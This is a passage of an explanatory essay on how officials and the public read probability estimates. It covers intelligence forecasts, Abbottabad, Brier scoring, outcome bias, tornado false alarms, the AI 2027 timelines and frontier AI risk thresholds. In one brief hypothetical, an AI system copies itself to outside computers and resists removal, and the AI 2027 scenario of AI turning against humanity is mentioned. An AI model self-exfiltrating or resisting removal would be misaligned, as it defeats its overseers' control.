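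Applying the table directly to AI risk would also be a mistake. Statements that officials gave a 10 percent chance were true about a third of the time, but the statements came from a questionnaire whose writer had picked claims that might well be true. If experts give an AI catastrophe a 1 percent or 10 percent chance, an official can't infer from this result that it is really much more likely.

The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement was true. For some surveys, Friedman wrote two opposite versions of each question. Half the officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent, or slightly less to allow for a tie. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110 percent. People seem to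 find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false.

An official asked only for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe may put that chance higher than one asked for the chance that it doesn't. Friedman recommends weighing several possibilities side by side. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Dividing the probability among centrifuges, rockets and other uses might have led the analysts to give more thought to rockets. The experts on the Delphi panel on AI risks took this approach when they divided their probability among five levels of harm.

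Overconfidence was fairly easy to reduce. A random group of 689 officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been too sure, and that nearly all of them would have scored better with less certainty. These officials averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 who read nothing (lower is better), and almost all of the gain came from giving less extreme answers. The improvement was modest, because answering "50 percent" to every question would still have scored better. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

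### Abbottabad as a coin toss

President Obama heard widely varying estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in Abbottabad. The leader of the CIA's search put it at 95 percent, and Michael Morell put it at 60. At a key meeting in March 2011, most people put it at about 80 percent, and a few went as low as 40 or 30. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion" and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

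Obama's figure of 50 percent was lower than nearly every estimate he had heard, though it may sound like a neutral summary of conflicting numbers. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, point out that the average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 is 69 percent. The lowest estimates came from a "Red Team" of analysts told to argue against the evidence, so those estimates deserved less weight. Without the 40, the average is 78 percent. In a radio interview published by WUSF (2014), a Florida public broadcaster, Friedman said that Obama had in effect given the most weight to the least credible estimates.

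Friedman and Zeckhauser use urns of marbles to explain why a range of estimates still implies a single figure. Suppose 40 percent of the marbles in one urn are red, and 80 percent in another. You must draw from one urn without knowing which is which, and you win if the marble is red. You are equally likely to have either urn, so your chance of winning is 60 percent. If you act as though it were 50 percent, you are assuming that you probably have the worse urn, and nothing in the example supports that.

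Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that officials should be cautious when they make a decision, by weighing how bad a failed raid would be, and not when they estimate a probability. Many people feel that a lower estimate is the prudent one, but an official who adjusted estimates to be safe would lower the chance that bin Laden is in the house and raise the chance of a terrorist attack, whatever the evidence. Similarly, an official who raises the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe to be on the safe side, and then also demands a wide margin of safety, counts the same caution twice.

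Taking the average works only when the advisers have the same evidence, which Morell said was the case over Abbottabad. Friedman and Zeckhauser give an example where it fails. Two analysts start out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that it is secretly importing arms and goes up to 30 percent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and goes up to 40. The average is 35, but someone who knew both facts should be more worried than either analyst. If the two clues are independent, the arithmetic is as follows:

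1. A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19.
2. The arms imports multiplied the first analyst's odds by about 8, and the exercises multiplied the second's by about 13.
3. Together they multiply the original odds by about 103, which makes them 103 to 19, or a chance of 84 percent.

A president who hears "30 percent" and "40 percent" can't work this out unless somebody also tells him what each figure is based on.

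In Abbottabad, then, Obama's coin toss turned odds of better than two to one into even odds. It can be argued that this did no harm. He ordered the raid while believing that the chance was only 50 percent, and a higher figure would have strengthened the case for going. But the error was harmless only because even odds were enough for him. A president who wanted at least a 60 percent chance before risking the lives of the soldiers would have called off a raid that his advisers' average supported. (That bin Laden was there doesn't show which estimate was best, a mistake that the next section takes up.)

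Friedman told an interviewer that he would have given Obama a single probability, a weighted average of the advisers' views, and said plainly how confident the advisers were.

### From hostage raids to AI

An official who hears that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.4, 3, 10 and 25 percent could easily conclude that nobody knows and call it fifty-fifty, as Obama did when his advisers disagreed about how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad house. Fifty percent was too low for Abbottabad, but for AI it would be higher than nearly every estimate an official is likely to hear. An official who instead ignores the numbers is treating the risk as zero. Averaging the estimates doesn't help unless they refer to the same event. Obama's advisers were all answering the same question, but the published AI estimates differ in what they count as a catastrophe and by when.

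None of the officials in these experiments was judging AI. There is some reason to think legislators would react to numbers in a similar way, because the online volunteers and the officers mostly reacted alike. But the hostage scenario used probabilities of 35 percent or more, while the dispute over AI is largely about figures between 0.1 and 25 percent, which people have less practice judging. Legislators also get much of their information from the news. The members of Congress who responded to the September 2026 warnings may have heard only that AI "could" kill everyone, which would put them in the position of the officials who read only words.

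Researchers could cheaply adapt the hostage experiment by having congressional staff read a short memo that describes an AI catastrophe as "very unlikely", as having a 10 percent chance or as having a 1 in 1,000 chance, and then rate their support for a pause and for further hearings.

It would be hard to predict from the military studies how officials would respond to numerical estimates of AI risk, because the cautious choice in those studies was obvious. Officials who saw numbers were more willing to hold back and gather information. With AI, holding back could mean stopping companies from releasing stronger models until someone has tested them, or delaying a law until the evidence is better. An official who thinks the technology is the greater danger will choose the first, and one who fears a bad law more will choose the second, even if both understand the same estimate.

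## Judging a forecast by a single outcome

Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad house when American special forces raided it in May 2011. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team had put the chance at 95 percent, but finding him there did not prove that estimate right or an estimate of 40 percent wrong, since events with a 40 percent chance happen two times in five. The outcome did favour the higher estimate, by 95 to 40. Someone who had trusted the two estimates equally beforehand should afterwards have trusted the higher one about 70 to 30.

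An estimate of 10 percent is even harder to check, because neither outcome would greatly surprise the forecaster. Some thinkers, including John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes according to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), have doubted that a unique event can have a probability at all. People who test forecasters get round the problem by collecting many unique events to which the same person gave the same probability.

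### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to each of *n* unrelated events, such as a coup, an election upset and a bank failure. If her estimates are good, the chance that none of them happens is 0.9ⁿ.

| Events given 10 percent | Chance that none happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 29 | 4.7% |

Researchers often start to doubt an assumption when it gives what they observed less than a 5 percent chance. If a forecaster gives each of a series of independent events a 10 percent chance, and 29 in a row don't happen, that standard gives a reason to think her estimate was too high. Her estimate could also be too low. If it were right, there would be a 7 percent chance of three or more events out of ten happening, so she could still blame bad luck. Four or more would be hard to explain that way, because the chance would be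 about 1 percent.

The smaller the probability, the longer the record needed to show that it was too high. If a forecaster gives each of a series of events a 1 percent chance, 299 must pass without one happening before anyone can say by the same standard that she was too pessimistic. At 0.1 percent, it takes almost 3,000. A single event can count heavily against a forecaster who was nearly certain, though. If something happens after she gave it a 0.1 percent chance, she was either very unlucky or badly wrong, and if she gave it zero, she was wrong.

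Like the chatbot calculation, this arithmetic assumes that the events are independent. One financial crisis could bring down a dozen banks, so 29 forecasts of bank failures are closer to one independent forecast than to 29.

### Scoring the forecasts

Once the outcomes are in, anyone can grade the forecasts with the Brier score, as the American researchers did with officials' answers. The outcome counts as 1 or 0, and lower scores are better:

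> score = (forecast − outcome)²

The last column below shows each forecast's average score over many events whose true chance is 10 percent. The 10 percent forecast averages 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average if the true chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.098 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.090 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.730 |

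The 10 percent forecast has the best average score because 10 percent is the true chance. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. But the 1 percent forecaster still beats the 10 percent forecaster nine times out of ten, by about 0.01 each time, and loses by 0.17 the one time the event happens. On a short record, the person who underestimates a risk will usually look like the better forecaster.

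A Brier score is also hard to interpret by itself. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a blog post on how to grade forecasters, a character hears that an oracle scored 0.085 on the forecasting website Metaculus and wonders if the questions were just easy. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance every morning that an asteroid will destroy a city that day will earn an almost perfect 0.0001, despite enormously overstating the danger. A score becomes useful when it can be compared with other people's scores on the same questions.

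### Quiet years

There will never be 29 independent cases of AI catastrophe to check a forecast against, so we can only ask how much each year without one should change our opinion. Suppose one view puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent per decade and another puts it at 0.1 percent, the risk is the same every year, and you start out thinking the two views are equally likely to be correct.

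If the 10 percent view is correct, the chance of getting through one year safely is 0.9 to the power of one tenth, or 98.95 percent. If the 0.1 percent view is correct, it is 99.99 percent. After one quiet year, your probability for the 10 percent view should be:

> 0.9895 ÷ (0.9895 + 0.9999) = 0.497

A person might think it equally likely that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent per decade or 0.1 percent per decade. After one year without a catastrophe, their confidence in the 10 percent figure should fall from 50 percent to about 49.7 percent. After ten such years it should be 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999), or 47.4 percent, and it would take about 280 years to fall to 5 percent. The absence of a catastrophe by 2036 would therefore be only weak evidence against Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, and would not refute it.

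Assuming a constant risk makes the quiet years look more informative than they probably are. Many people who worry about AI expect most of the danger to come with systems that don't exist yet. If someone thinks there is no risk until AI can run a company without people, they learn nothing about the risk from the years before that.

Other evidence can distinguish the two views much faster if they lead to different forecasts about what will happen along the way. Suppose people who hold the 10 percent view see a 60 percent chance that, within three years, an AI system will copy itself to outside computers and resist attempts to remove it, while those who hold the 0.1 percent view see a 15 percent chance. If it happens, the odds shift by 4 to 1, and the probability that the 10 percent view is right rises from 50 to 80 percent. If it doesn't, that probability falls to 32 percent. Either result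 would be far stronger evidence than a quiet decade. Technical results, such as a reliable way of detecting whether a model is deceiving its users, could also shift the odds quickly. Both sides would have to write down their forecasts beforehand, because people can easily convince themselves afterwards that they expected the result.

A catastrophe that left survivors would be strong evidence about which forecast was better. One event that met the Delphi panel's threshold of a million deaths would raise confidence in the 10 percent forecast over the 0.1 percent forecast from 50 to 99 percent. But nobody would be left to score forecasts after extinction, so extinction forecasts can only be scored when the event hasn't happened, and the lowest forecast will always score best. After a decade without extinction, the 0.1 percent forecaster would have a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.000001,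 and the 10 percent forecaster would have 0.01. Forecasters who care about their reputations therefore have a reason to give low numbers whatever they believe, because if extinction occurred, nobody would be left to hold a low forecast against them.

### Outcome bias

Most people tend to read much more into an outcome than it can support. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) shows this with medical decisions. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania read several cases, including one about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and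 −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor had known the same things in both cases.

Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had also rated decisions higher when the outcomes were good. Four of the eight insisted that they had ignored the outcomes, but their ratings showed that none of them had.

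The students may have suspected that the doctor knew something the story left out. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment, in which 40 people judged simple bets decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man chose an 80 percent chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

The original study had only twenty students, but its result has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 adults, each of whom read only one version. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Unlike the original students, most of them thought the outcome should count. The 44 who said it shouldn't still rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

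Judging by results is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey note that when you don't know what a decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that she decided badly. This applies to many AI forecasts. When a forecaster offers a gut feeling without reasons, outsiders can check only the outcome, so they naturally rely on it. If she publishes her reasons, they can judge those too.

### The wrong side of 50 percent

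These experiments were about decisions. When people judge a probability forecast, they often check only whether it was above or below 50 percent. They consider a forecaster who gave 70 percent right if the event happened and wrong if it didn't. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner called this the "wrong side of maybe" fallacy.

The 2016 American presidential election is the best-known case. On the eve of the vote, the statistics site FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29 percent chance, the New York Times gave him 15 percent and HuffPost about 2 percent. When he won, a lot of people concluded that the forecasters had all been wrong. By the Brier score, all three did worse than a coin toss, which would have earned 0.25:

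| Forecaster | Trump's chance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 29% | 0.50 |
| New York Times | 15% | 0.72 |
| HuffPost | 2% | 0.96 |

But the three forecasts were very different. An event with a 29 percent chance is more likely than two heads in a row, while an event with a 2 percent chance is less likely than five in a row. Trump's win was about fourteen times as likely on FiveThirtyEight's forecast as on HuffPost's, so a reader who had trusted the two sites equally had good reason to prefer FiveThirtyEight afterwards. One election still couldn't show that 29 percent was the correct figure, and the same result would have fitted a forecast of 45 percent better.

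Expressing the forecasts as chances of winning may have added to the surprise. In five studies, Shen and Nero found that people think the favourite is more likely to win when they read its chance of winning than when they read the equivalent margin. A 71 percent chance for Clinton therefore sounds safer than a lead of three or four points, even if both come from the same model.

The wording of a forecast also affects how people judge it afterwards. "A 75 percent chance that Seattle will lose the Super Bowl" and "a 25 percent chance that Seattle will win" are the same forecast, but according to *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions*, people judge a forecast to be more accurate when the outcome it names happens. After a decade without an AI catastrophe, a forecaster who gave a 90 percent chance of avoiding one would probably seem wiser than a forecaster who gave a 10 percent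 chance of having one. *Boundary effect*, a paper on how people judge ranges in hindsight, suggests that once El Niño has arrived, "at least a 50% chance" can seem better to some listeners than an exact 60 percent, because it implies that the true figure is higher. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" would have the same advantage if an AI catastrophe happened.

Nearly all published estimates of AI catastrophe are below 50 percent, so judging forecasts only by which side of 50 percent they fall on makes these estimates equivalent. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, the concerned group's 25 percent and the sceptics' 0.1 percent would all get the same verdict whether or not a catastrophe happened, even though the concerned group's estimate is 250 times the sceptics'.

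### False alarms

If people read "10 percent" as a prediction that an event will happen, they will see the years that pass without it as a false alarm. Many forecasters fear that false alarms teach the public to ignore warnings. The most evidence on this comes from tornadoes, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms.

Some research finds that false alarms in tornado warnings do harm. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes in areas with more and fewer false alarms, allowing for differences such as tornado strength. It estimated 12 to 29 percent more deaths where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between areas. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted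 the National Weather Service less and were less inclined to respond to the next one. Tornadoes that arrived without a warning also lowered trust.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) used four surveys of more than 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States and reached a different conclusion. About 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning of the previous five years had been a false alarm. Yet people's impressions of how common false alarms were were unrelated to their county's record, and the record didn't predict whether they said they had taken shelter. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to have protected themselves.

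Some of the conflict may come from what each team measured. Lim and colleagues relied on people's accounts of what they did, while Simmons and Sutter counted deaths. Death counts don't depend on memory, but the calculation may have missed other differences between areas. People also disagree about what a false alarm is. In a survey of 804 residents that Lim and colleagues describe, some counted a tornado that passed a few miles away as a false alarm, and others did not know what the term meant. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms can do harm, but that the public forgives or fails to notice many of them.

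Psychologists have also tested whether it helps to state the uncertainty in advance. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc had about 300 students play the manager of a road company through 120 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salting the roads, or save the money and risk a $6,000 penalty if it froze. Some saw only a forecast temperature, while others also saw the chance of frost, such as 20 percent. Partway through, the researchers doubled the size of the forecast errors.

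When the forecast errors grew, everyone's decisions got worse, but less so for students who saw the chance of frost. Their average extra cost per night, compared with the best possible strategy, rose from $91 to $355, while the extra cost for students who saw only the temperature rose from $140 to $521. Students who saw the chance of frost also trusted the forecasts more throughout, though their trust fell about as much as everyone else's when the errors grew. If the bad forecasts came at the start of the game, the advantage disappeared, and trust stayed low even after the forecasts improved.

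*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a second version, in which a computer advised the students when to salt roads and the researchers varied how readily it advised salting. Salting whenever the chance of frost was at least 20 percent was best for the students' budgets, but advice to salt at that threshold was a false alarm 64 percent of the time. Lowering the false alarm rate slightly, to 60 percent, made no significant difference to whether students followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding the probability of frost to the advice improved both.

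Even the best advice can seem "wrong" most of the time. If a government takes precautions against every 10 percent risk of disaster, most of those disasters would never have happened anyway, and voters who judge by results may decide that alarmists are running it.

In the road game, when the chance of frost was only about 17 to 23 percent, students who saw the figure salted less often than those who didn't, although salting was worth the money. They seem to have thought a 20 percent chance was too small to act on. AI risk estimates are mostly in this range or below it, so giving a number may keep the public's trust but still lead some people to do nothing.

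### "AI 2027"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027", a scenario of how AI could automate its own development within a few years and, in one version, turn against humanity. The year in the title makes it look like a prediction that anyone can check on 31 December 2027.

*AI 2027* was not meant as a firm prediction that its scenario would happen on schedule. *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, asks whether the team really thinks things will move this fast and answers, "Sort of no." While the team was writing, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for an "intelligence explosion", when AI research starts to speed itself up, moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing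 everything would have been annoying.

The most likely year can be different from the median, which is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the event will have happened. Here is an invented forecast to show how:

| Year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 35% |

The forecaster considers 2027 the most likely single year for the event but gives it only a 25 percent chance of happening that year, and the cumulative probability passes 50 percent only in 2028. If 2027 ended without the event, the forecaster's 35 percent probability that it would have happened by then would earn a Brier score of 0.12, where lower is better. That is better than a coin toss (0.25) but much worse than a sceptic's forecast of 5 percent (0.0025).

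Kokotajlo's medians have since moved in both directions. His more recent medians are for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Date of estimate | Event | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | intelligence explosion | 2028 |
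| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid 2028 |

The latest shift in the table comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which begins, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The main reasons were new models that did better than expected and a new estimate of how quickly AI is learning to handle longer tasks. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by FutureSearch, a company that had made its own, more cautious forecasts for the project, reports that three of the forecasters moved towards later dates during 2025, and that two of them, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved back towards earlier ones in early 2026.

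The press mostly reported these medians as dates. The Gentle Light, a news digest, reported that "AI 2027" had originally predicted fully autonomous coding in 2027 and that the forecasters had now moved the date to the early 2030s. Lifland's median was then early 2032, but Kokotajlo's was late 2029. The digest gave neither man's range. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises a January 2026 post in which the forecasters answered such accounts, pointing out that they had never been confident that human-level AI would arrive in 2027. Three months later, AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) got the size of the new shift about right in its headline and explained that the figures were medians.

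Forecasters should change their estimates when evidence comes in, but someone who has read only that the date went from 2027 to the 2030s and back again may conclude that they are guessing. Readers would have had good reason to suspect a bias towards early dates if the date had slipped by one year every year, but it has moved in both directions. New evidence can also make a forecast less precise. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should reduce its uncertainty on average but could easily increase it, particularly if progress turned out slower and spread the possible dates over more years.

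"AI 2027" describes many intermediate developments, which are a better test of it than the year in its title. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that reality was moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario. If that pace holds, what the scenario describes for the end of 2027 would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. Outsiders should check this self-assessment, and the scenario is specific enough that they can. The update also states that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by governments slowing development won't count against them.

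### Forecasts that nobody can score

Intelligence reports have rarely allowed this kind of checking. To measure the accuracy of 99 forecasts from 41 highly regarded American reports, Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, first had to supply the missing probabilities. The forecasts used phrases like "we cannot rule out", so they turned each one into a question with a definite answer. Then they asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and say what probability the text implied.

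The readers often disagreed. At least two readers estimated a probability for 83 of the forecasts, and in 22 of those cases their estimates were 50 percentage points or more apart. The readers' own opinions also slightly affected how they interpreted the forecasts. When the readers' average estimates were treated as the reports' forecasts, the typical error was 42 percentage points, compared with 30 for a prediction market in which people across the intelligence agencies bet points on the same questions. Events that the reports seemed to give a 60 to 80 percent chance happened only a third of the time.

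The writer of one of those reports could object that readers had misunderstood him, and nobody could prove otherwise. Vague wording protects a forecaster in this way even if he doesn't intend it to. Jacob Coxon said in 2026 that AI's developers think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade," and that statement will be just as true if we all survive to 2030. Hubinger's figure is slightly easier to score, but the result depends on what he meant. If the event he forecast doesn't happen within his decade, "more than 10 percent" would get a Brier score of 0.01 if he meant 11 percent and 0.64 if he meant 80.

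Demanding numbers that can be scored also has drawbacks. Someone has to write the questions, and a precise question can miss what the reader cares about. For example, Stastny and Lehner replace a phrase like "widespread violence" with a clash that kills at least 100 people within a week, with at least ten dead on each side. A conflict that killed 99 would count as a "no". Questions that resolve within months are also much easier to score than questions about 2036, so forecasters who are judged by their scores may favour them and neglect larger dangers.

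The scoring method can also mislead. Stastny and Lehner present their results as plain differences between forecast and outcome because these are easy to understand, though they checked that Brier scores showed the same pattern. Forecasters who knew they would be graded on plain differences would do best on average by forecasting zero for any event with a 10 percent chance.

A score also measures only the forecasts, not the explanations that come with them. After reading the reports, analysts in Stastny and Lehner's study sometimes changed their own estimates in the opposite direction from the one the report suggested. They did so 37 times, and 32 of those times they ended up closer to the truth. They had evidently learned something from the explanations that the reports' conclusions had missed.

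## How risk thresholds and safety cases turn estimates into pass or fail

The decision to release a new AI model is usually a yes or no, so however carefully the company has estimated the risk, someone has to turn the estimate into a category. The students who played the manager of a road company had the same problem each night when they decided whether to salt the roads, and those who salted at a 20 percent chance of frost weren't mistaking it for a certainty.

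A risk threshold is a level of risk or capability that companies and regulators choose in advance. They also decide what must happen when a system reaches it, such as stronger safeguards or a delay. Misreading starts when other people hear only whether the system reached the threshold.

### What the verdict hides

Suppose a regulator bans any AI system that has more than a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage in its first year.

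| System | Chance of the damage | Expected loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | $90 million | pass |
| B | 1.1% | $110 million | fail |
| C | 40% | $4 billion | fail |

Systems A and B are almost equally dangerous but get opposite verdicts, while B and C get the same verdict even though the damage is 36 times as likely with C. Nobody can estimate such risks to within a fifth of a percentage point, so a second team of assessors might easily pass B and fail A. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because some systems would always fall just above it and others just below.

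Several systems that each pass can also add up to a large risk. If a company releases ten systems like A, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one causes the damage is 1 − 0.991¹⁰, or 8.6 percent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how American regulators of rocket launches handled a similar problem. They used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

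### Limits on probability and severity

Koessler and her colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI want AI companies to set risk thresholds, which are limits that combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. For example, a company might decide that releasing a model must not raise the chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points.

The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them, but very different dangers can then have the same result. A 1 in 10 chance of ten deaths and a 1 in a million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death. Regulators in other industries more often set separate limits for accidents of different sizes.

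Many regulators also set two thresholds. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two thresholds, regulators commonly require operators to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A plant slightly above the lower threshold can therefore stay open while its operator works to reduce the risk.

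Risk thresholds depend on how much risk a society will tolerate. Koessler and colleagues compare British limits for transporting dangerous substances with Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. A 1 in 10 million chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people is acceptable under the British limits but unacceptable under the Swiss ones, which are 100,000 times stricter. Someone told only that a risk is "unacceptable" can't tell whether the risk is high or the limit is strict.

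The main advantage of fixing a limit in advance is that a company can't see its estimate first and then decide that much risk is acceptable. But the company can still lower the estimate. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate among separate assessors, so that one judges how likely terrorists are to acquire a germ, another how likely they are to grow enough of it, and so on. This helps only if the assessors don't all err in the same direction. If each of five assessors underestimates a probability by a fifth, the product falls by about two-thirds, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33.

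### Why companies measure capability instead

The larger difficulty is that nobody can estimate these probabilities reliably. Past cases are lacking, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to work out capability thresholds, and then base release decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. It is much easier to test whether a model explains how to make a weapon than to estimate the chance that someone will use that weapon.

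Here is how the conversion might work, with invented numbers:

1. A company decides that its model may raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack by at most 0.1 percentage points.
2. It assumes that 20 groups a year will attempt an attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model. The total risk is about 0.02 percent.
3. It judges that a model able to guide a beginner through the whole process would raise each group's chance to 1 in 10,000. The total would then be 0.2 percent, an increase of 0.18 points, which is over the limit.
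4. If filters stop nine groups in ten from getting the help, the increase falls to about 0.018 points.

The company can now require any model able to guide beginners to have filters at least that good. This rule is much easier to apply than a probability, but it no longer shows the 20 groups or the 0.1 points. If the number of groups doubles, so does the risk, but the model's capability and its pass-or-fail result stay the same.

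Capability test results are also uncertain near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is solving 40 percent of a set of 50 tasks. A model that can solve 45 percent of such tasks in the long run will still score below 40 percent about one time in five.

### What the current frameworks measure

Three leading companies publish rules of this kind: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The European Union's counterpart is the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for the most advanced models.

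| Framework | What the company measures | What triggers a response | Probability of harm in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ability to help make weapons, commit sabotage or automate research | reaching one of four capability thresholds | none |
| OpenAI | ability in three areas, including biology and chemistry | reaching a defined level, or being unable to rule it out | none |
| Google DeepMind | ability to enable severe harm | approaching or reaching a "Critical Capability Level" | none |
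| EU code | abilities, plus an estimate of each major risk | reaching a tier that the company defines itself | the company may include one |

Anthropic uses numbers to define its capability threshold for automated research, which is met if its models could replace all its research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason. For harm, it instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that, for example, small groups will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. That wording leaves it unclear whether an increase from 1 in a million to 2 in a million would count as significant.

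Crossing one of Anthropic's thresholds no longer means an automatic stop. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the policy's first version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. It can still choose to pause. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company's head, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with the pace of development. The reason Amodei gave was the speed of the whole field, though a reader might think a model had failed a test.

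A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold can still be a close call. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't specify their probability. It addresses likelihood mainly by tracking only capabilities whose harm is "plausible", one of five criteria listed by The Decoder. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's doubts about the Astra model to expert assessments and a few days of test results. OpenAI is vaguer about when a safeguard is good enough. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*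 criticizes the sections on safeguards for not stating how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added another kind of threshold, "Tracked Capability Levels", in some fields. Before a broad release, an internal body must approve a written safety case, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, which follows changes in companies' terms. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April version, calls it an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

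The EU code comes closest to the proposal by Koessler and colleagues, and Markus Anderljung was one of its vice-chairs. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, though they may express the estimates in words. They then compare each estimate with tiers they set beforehand. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Lohn's brief, explains that the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, but that each company chooses how much risk it finds acceptable. Two companies could therefore follow the code and reach opposite verdicts on the same model. However, companies must show their reasoning to the EU's AI Office in a report before the model goes on the market, as the law firm BCLP notes, which makes it harder to choose a tier because it is convenient.

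### How a safety case works

When a model reaches a capability threshold, the company has to justify releasing it. The justification may be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

Safety cases consist of claims, evidence for the claims, and arguments that connect the two. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model isn't capable enough to make cyberattacks much worse. The argument runs from a broad claim down to a test result:

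1. Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. This holds if the model adds no unacceptable risk through familiar kinds of attack and none through new kinds.
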